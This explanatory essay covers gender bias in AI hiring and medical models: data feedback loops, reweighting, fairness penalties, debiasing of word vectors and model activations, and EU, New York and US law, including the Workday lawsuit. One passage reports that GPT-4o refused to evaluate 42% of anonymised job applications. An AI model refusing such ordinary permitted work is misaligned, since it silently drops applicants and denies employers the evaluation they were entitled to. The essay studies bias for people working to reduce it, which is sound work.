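A company that retrains its hiring model on recent hires feeds the model's earlier choices back into it. Suppose women are 30% of hires, so the odds that a new hire is a woman are 30 to 70, and each retraining cuts those odds by a tenth. Women's share of hires would fall to 27.8% after the first retraining, 25.8% after the second and 23.8% after the third. After ten, it would be 13%. No single drop would look alarming, and each new model would match its own training data fairly well.

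Such a loop is possible. To build a model, pymetrics compared at least 50 of an employer's current staff, treated as examples of success, with random people from its database. If an earlier model had helped to choose those staff, its selection patterns would carry over to the new one. But pymetrics also tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Bommasani and colleagues did not follow models through successive rounds, and direct evidence from employers is missing.

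The best evidence about gender comes from laboratory simulations. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2023), Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto repeatedly added models' outputs to later models' training data. One task was to identify activities and the people doing them, as in the earlier study in which a model exaggerated how many cooks were women. Bias stayed fairly stable when a model's outputs resembled random samples from its training data. It grew when the model always gave its most likely answer, which can turn a 70% majority in the data into 100% of the model's answers.

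Feedback loops can also involve people. In experiments by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and chose "sad" 53% of the time. A model trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time, and new participants who worked with that model became more likely to choose "sad". In another experiment, people who had seen an image generator's pictures of financial managers, most of which showed white men, became more likely to pick a white man as the financial manager.

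Language models now learn partly from text that other models wrote, so the same thing could happen on a much larger scale. In simulations, Sierra Wyllie, Ilia Shumailov and Nicolas Papernot (2024) found that training successive models on earlier models' output can reduce both fairness and the representation of minorities, even when the original data were unbiased. The simulations only partly imitate what developers do, which is to filter such text and mix it with human writing. In the hiring tests, bias against women also did not increase steadily from older language models to newer ones.

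Several things can slow or stop a loop. If the company in the example trained its model on all its past hires instead of only the latest, women's share would fall to 26.1% after three rounds instead of 23.8%. If half its hires came through a route that the model didn't influence, and women stayed at 30% of those, women's overall share would settle at about 28%. A model that exactly reproduced the proportions in its data would stop the decline, but it would also keep women at 30% however many well-qualified women applied.

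To narrow a gap that has widened through use, a hiring model needs data that its own selections haven't filtered. An employer can get this data by interviewing some applicants the model would reject.

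## Corrections at each stage, and what the law requires

Developers have many techniques for closing a gender gap, but most fail when they target the wrong source of bias. *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (2020) sorts the techniques by when developers use them: before training, by changing the data; during training, by changing how the model learns; or after training, by changing the finished model. This order helps with planning, but the choice of technique depends on where the bias arose.

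| Source of bias | Correction that can work | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Too few women in the data | Collect more real records of women, or give existing ones more weight | Women who resemble those the system will serve |
| A label that measures women less well | Predict something else | A better measure, such as illness instead of spending |
| Biased past decisions | Interview some applicants the model would reject, and learn from the results | An employer willing to make some extra mistakes |
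| One rule for groups that differ | Separate cut-offs or sex-specific models | Enough women to fit the second rule, and permission to use sex |
| A model that exaggerates its data | Constrain its predictions | A decision about the right proportions |
| An objective that rewards unequal treatment | Optimise a different quantity | A company that accepts lower profit, or a regulator that insists |

Sometimes none of the corrections in the middle column is available. Amazon's engineers could neutralise the terms they knew about in their recruiting tool, but couldn't rule out others. Software that guesses gender from a face can't correctly classify non-binary people, whatever its training data. If developers have no trustworthy label and no way to test the result, the remaining option is to not build the system.

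### Reweighting past decisions

Counting every woman's record more heavily can't correct biased hiring records, because the share of women with the label "hired" stays the same. The computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders devised a method that gives hired and rejected women different weights. Each record gets

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The top line is how common a combination, such as "woman and hired", would be if gender and hiring were unrelated. The bottom line is how common it is in the records.

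In the earlier example, the company's managers hired 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. Half the applicants were women and the managers hired 30% of all applicants, so hired women would make up 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of the records if gender made no difference. They make up 10%, so each hired woman's record gets a weight of 0.15/0.10 = 1.5.

| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired women | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
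| Rejected women | 80 | 0.875 | 70 |
| Hired men | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Rejected men | 60 | 1.17 | 70 |

Each group now counts as 30 hires and 70 rejections, so gender on its own no longer predicts who gets hired.

The method assumes that the women and the men deserved to be hired at the same rate, which was true in this example because 50 of each were qualified. An assumption of equal rates would be false for a disease that affects 40% of men and 20% of women. Weighting the data in the same way would give a woman with a 30% chance of being ill a predicted risk of about 42%, and a man with the same chance about 22%. As a result, the model would wrongly flag more healthy women and miss more ill men.

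Even when the assumption holds, the correction is only partial. The 20 qualified women whom the managers hired count as 30, and the 30 they rejected count as about 26. A model given both gender and qualifications therefore learns that a qualified woman has a 53% chance of being hired, compared with 72% for a qualified man. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 19 but doesn't close, because the weights balance all women against all men, not qualified women against qualified men. To balance qualified applicants directly, developers would need to know who they were, and then they could train the model on that information instead of the managers' decisions.

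### Constraints and cut-offs

Developers can also leave the data alone and change what training rewards. One way is to add a penalty for unequal treatment:

penalised error = error + λ × gap

Here the gap is the difference between men's and women's selection rates, and λ is the number of points of error that the developers will accept to close the gap by one point. Suppose one model is wrong about 10% of people and has a gap of 20 points, while another is wrong about 12% and has a gap of 5. If λ is 0.1, they score 12 and 12.5, and training selects the first because its score is lower. If λ is 0.2, they score 14 and 13, and training selects the second. Data cannot determine the right value of λ, because λ expresses how much the developers care about closing the gap.

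They also have to choose which gap to penalise. If a model copies the managers' decisions perfectly, it has no false negatives when judged by the label "hired", so a penalty on unequal false-negative rates would not change it, but a penalty on unequal selection rates would. Error rates are therefore the better target when the labels are accurate, as with a confirmed diagnosis, and selection rates are better when there is good reason to distrust the labels.

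After training, developers can set separate cut-offs for men and women. In the earlier example of CV scores, men averaged 75 and women 73, and the employer interviewed everyone above 85. Lowering the women's cut-off to 83 would raise the share of women who pass from 11.5% to 15.9%, the same as for men. This needs no retraining, and an outsider can see exactly how large the adjustment is.

Adjusting scores or cut-offs by sex after training is the correction most likely to break the law. Since 1991, US federal law has prohibited employers from adjusting employment test scores by sex or using different cut-offs for women and men. A penalty during training can have much the same effect on who gets an interview without a visible second cut-off, and it is less clear how US courts would treat it. Hospitals may still use separate cut-offs for a blood test when the reason is a physical difference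 between women and men.

### Whether outcomes should be equal

Suppose a company has 60 places, 100 women and 100 men apply, and it picks only qualified people. A rule of equal selection rates gives 30 places to each group. If 50 women and 50 men are qualified, each qualified applicant has a 60% chance. But if 50 men and only 30 women are qualified, every qualified woman gets a place and 20 qualified men don't. The rule is fair in the first case and unfair in the second, but the company usually can't tell which case it is in, because it never learns how the people it rejected would have done.

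Supporters of equal selection rates argue that when nobody can observe merit, equality is a more reasonable starting point than the opinions of managers who may be biased. A real difference in qualifications may also reflect earlier discrimination, for instance if employers gave men the better assignments. And hiring more women produces the missing evidence about their performance.

Opponents answer that employers choose individuals, and that a man who loses a place to a less qualified woman has done nothing to deserve it. Equal rates can also hide poor selection, since an employer could meet the target by choosing 30 women at random. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that someone could even deliberately pick weak candidates from a group, then cite their poor results as a reason to reject the group.

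The opponents have the better argument in medicine, since many diseases really are more common in one sex. Equalising error rates can also make a score mean different things for men and women. In hiring, much depends on where the labels came from. If an investigation shows that managers marked women down, equal rates are probably closer to the truth than the records are. Without such evidence, a gap in selection rates should prompt an investigation rather than an automatic adjustment of the results.

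### Word vectors that kept their bias

A correction can remove the measured bias and leave most of the bias in place. Bolukbasi and colleagues tried in 2016 to clean the vectors in word embeddings. They found the direction *g* that separates words such as "he" from words such as "she", and then removed it from every word that should be neutral:

w′ = w − (w · g)g

The term w · g measures how far the word's vector extends along the gender direction. After the subtraction, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", so a test that compares those distances finds no bias.

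Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2019 that the cleaned vectors still contained information about gender. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards women before the cleaning and the 500 that had leaned most towards men, and used software to sort the cleaned vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original leanings of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the cleaning. In a second test, a classifier trained on 1,000 words correctly predicted the original leanings of 89% of 4,000 others.

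The reason is that words associated with women are also close to each other. "Nurse" had lost its link to "she" but was still near "receptionist" and "caregiver". A program that uses the vectors can learn the gender association from these neighbours, much as a hiring model can infer gender from membership of a women's club. Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed what their main test measured, so the test could not detect the remaining bias.

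### Asking a language model to be neutral

An employer who uses a commercial language model can't reweight its training data or add a penalty to its training, but can easily add an instruction to the prompt. In the PNAS study of CV writing and screening, asking the models to be neutral changed almost nothing. Asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to Carrasco Farré's comments for SMC España, far more than the original gap of about 2.7% in mostly male occupations. On the earlier curve, raising women's average from 73 by 20% would let about 60% of them pass the cut-off, compared with 16% of the men. Carrasco Farré says that in his experience many companies rely on instructions of this kind.

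Most models in hiring tests slightly favour women, and asking them to be neutral doesn't reliably correct this. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* had five models score 60 Japanese-format résumés from 1 to 10, each under 12 men's and 12 women's names. Résumés with women's names averaged 0.16 points higher. When the researchers told the models, in Japanese, to ignore the candidate's name and gender completely, the gap was still 0.14 points. That small a drop could easily be due to chance. They tried only one wording, so another might work better.

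*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* tested two other instructions on older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. One asked for the reasons behind each answer, and the other cited the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion. Neither consistently reduced the differences between women and men. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anybody.

In the Japanese test, deleting the names removed nearly all of women's advantage. This was almost inevitable, because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name. Real résumés contain many other clues to gender, so deleting names would help less in practice. The deletion also happened to show how much the scores varied at random. Models gave different scores to the two identical texts in 17% of pairs, although the researchers had set the temperature to zero to keep the answers as constant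 as possible.

The software replaced each name with a placeholder that marked it as private, and GPT-4o then refused to evaluate 42% of the applications. The researchers attribute the refusals to a conflict with the model's safety training or filters. An employer who didn't check for refusals could lose those applicants without knowing it.

### Editing the model's internal representation

Someone who can inspect a model's internal calculations has another option. While a language model processes a CV, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can feed it many pairs of texts that differ only in gender, average the difference between their activations, and so find a direction *v* that corresponds to gender. They then set every candidate's position along that direction to the same neutral value *c*:

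x′ = x − (x · v)v + cv

If women's CVs are typically at 3 on this scale and men's at −1, the edit moves both to 1 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested ways to reduce bias when language models screen job candidates. Simple instructions against bias had worked in earlier, artificial tests, but failed when the researchers added realistic details to the prompt, such as a description of the company's culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by race or gender by up to 12%, in favour of women and Black candidates. Editing the activations of several open models usually reduced the differences to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%, with little loss of general ability. This method also worked when the only clue to a candidate's background was the name of a college.

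Like the method that failed to remove gender bias from word vectors, this one removes a single direction. But Karvonen and Marks tested it on the model's decisions, which matter more to an applicant than whether a classifier can still find traces of gender inside the model. Their results cover only a few older models and one kind of task. The edit also requires access to the model's internals, so an employer who pays to use a closed model would have to ask the supplier to make it. Hospitals should be wary of the edit because a medical model sometimes needs to account for a patient's sex.

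### The EU's AI Act and the building of a system

The European Union's AI Act regulates the early stages of development in most detail. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including software for recruitment and judging creditworthiness, and AI in many medical devices. *Article 10* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to use data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. They must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to prevent and reduce them.

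Besides the representation of women in the data, these duties cover labelling, design choices and developers' assumptions about what the data measure. A company that treats past hiring decisions as a record of ability would therefore have to address that assumption. Article 10 also specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, such as a hiring model retrained on the people it selected. A separate article requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much.

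The Act doesn't specify how large a gap is too large, or which measure of fairness to use. *It's complicated* (2025) notes that the Act concentrates on the data that go into a system and doesn't define the methods for correcting them. Technical standards are meant to supply the detail, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). They published a standard on quality management in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

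The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring and credit software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally doesn't have to meet the duties unless its developer changes the design significantly. This gives a company with a doubtful hiring tool a reason to release it before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

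The Act bans few systems outright. Since 2 December 2026, the bans have covered AI that makes realistic intimate images of people without their consent, a practice the legislators describe as sexual violence, particularly against women. A hiring tool that is biased against women is not banned, but its developer has to correct the bias.

### Whether the exception for sensitive data covers sex

Developers can't test for gender bias without knowing or guessing people's gender, and some may believe that European privacy law forbids them to record it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to "special categories" of data. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of compliance questions for developers, gives comparing accuracy across gender or ethnicity as an example of processing such data.

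Ethnicity is a special category, but sex and gender are not. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* consists of race and ethnicity, politics, religion and philosophy, union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data that identify people. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) also notes that gender is missing but goes too far in concluding that companies can store gender "without further constraints". The GDPR's ordinary rules still apply, so a company needs a lawful reason to collect the data and may collect only what it needs.

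A developer who only wants to compare women with men therefore doesn't need the AI Act's exception for sensitive data. But a developer who wants to test how gender combines with other characteristics may need it, for example to use data on ethnicity or health to find out whether a tool fails Black women or pregnant women. The exception allows this if no other data would do, including synthetic or anonymised data, and if the developer restricts access to the data and deletes it afterwards.

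Until 2026, the exception covered only developers of high-risk systems. The amendment extended it to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI, such as a company that wants to check a chatbot for bias. These added groups may use the exception, but the amendment states that it creates no obligation to look for bias.

### New York's audits

New York City regulates the testing stage through Local Law 144, which Gao and colleagues date to July 2023. The law applies to employers who use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, comparing people by sex, by ethnicity and by both together. Audits can therefore reveal a problem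 that affects mainly Black women.

But the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 for women and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant might then cite it in a lawsuit.

The method can also make a gap look smaller than it is. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor counts the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. If men average 75 and women 73, as before, and there are equal numbers of each, about 54% of the men and 46% of the women score above the median. The ratio is 0.85, which is above four-fifths, but at the employer's actual cut-off of 85 it is 0.72. Pooling many occupations would hide still more, since gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Carrasco Farré therefore recommends auditing each occupation separately.

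Few employers seem to publish audits. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation. But in December 2025 state auditors reported at least 17 possible violations at 32 companies where the city's enforcement agency had found only one.

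### US discrimination law and the federal retreat

American federal law has no equivalent of Article 10. It prohibits certain results, however an employer chooses people. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as sex, from indirect discrimination, which can arise from a neutral-looking practice. American lawyers call these disparate treatment and disparate impact, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both in employment.

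In a disparate-impact case, applicants must first show that a particular practice excludes women at a higher rate than men. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If it does, the applicants can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs with less harm to women.

The law can apply to an employer's choice of objective. If a company ranks staff by days worked and so penalises maternity leave, it would have to explain why days worked matter. Employees could propose ranking by results per day worked instead. They wouldn't need to show that anyone intended to discriminate.

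The law also protects men, so an employer whose language model prefers women to men with identical CVs could face a claim. So could an employer that corrects a gap clumsily. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city of New Haven had broken the law by discarding the results of a promotion exam because of the race of the people who passed, without strong evidence that using the results would have been illegal. An employer is probably safer finding and correcting a gap before the software has ranked any real applicants.

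The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the ban on disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that on 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop relying on the ban. The EEOC has deleted its guidance on measuring the effects of hiring algorithms.

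A presidential order can't repeal an act of Congress, so applicants can still sue. But they are in a weaker position than the EEOC, which can investigate an employer and demand its records. A rejected applicant seldom knows that software was involved and has no access to the selection rates.

### The Workday case

The most important private lawsuit is against Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Mobley asked in November 2025 to add sex discrimination claims and three more plaintiffs, and the court allowed the late change.

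Workday doesn't employ the people it screens, so the court first had to decide whether those people could sue it. Akin's *Court allows discrimination claims against AI hiring tool to proceed* explains that the judge, Rita Lin, accepted that Workday could count as the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly handed it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. This matters for correcting bias because a supplier can change a model that hundreds of employers share, while an employer may not know how the model works.

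On 22 June 2026 Lin mostly rejected Workday's latest attempt to dismiss claims. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that California's discrimination law can apply even to people outside the state who applied for jobs outside it, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Lin also allowed a disability claim, which alleges that the software used gaps in employment as a proxy for illness. Women could make a similar argument about gaps for childcare, although the ruling didn't address that. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds and, according to HR Dive, a claim about Workday's own hiring.

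The ruling decides only which claims can continue. No court has found that the software discriminated against anyone. Workday calls the allegations false and says that its tools consider qualifications, not protected traits, and that it tests them rigorously. Excluding protected traits is a weak defense, because a model can discriminate through proxies without any data on gender. The test data would be better evidence, but the plaintiffs can't see it. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, another judge ruled in May 2026 that lawyer–client confidentiality protects the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. A company can therefore cite its bias tests publicly without having to disclose the data in court.

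### Where the rules stop

The largest gap in these rules is that they don't cover the choice of objective. Suppose a European lender builds a model to find the customers who will pay the most in late fees. Article 10 will require the lender to use representative data, examine its assumptions and look for bias. The lender could do all this well and keep the same goal, because these duties apply to the data used to predict profit, not to the decision to predict profit. New York's auditors don't ask about the objective either. They would see its effects on selection rates, but only in hiring and promotion.

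Laws against indirect discrimination can apply to a system's objective because of its results, as they did in the Dutch and French findings against Meta over job adverts. These laws work only after the harm has occurred, and only if somebody notices it, gathers evidence and complains, which a woman who never saw the advert is unlikely to do. The AI Act's high-risk category includes systems intended for targeting job adverts, so from December 2027 some duties may apply to them before anyone complains. It is less certain whether a platform's general advertising system falls into that category.

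Stereotypes are mostly outside the rules too. An image generator that draws nearly every engineer as a man doesn't reject anyone, and neither does a chatbot that tells a woman to ask for a lower salary than a man in the same job. She is using the chatbot herself and no employer is screening her, so New York's audits don't cover the advice, and the AI Act's recruitment rules probably don't either.
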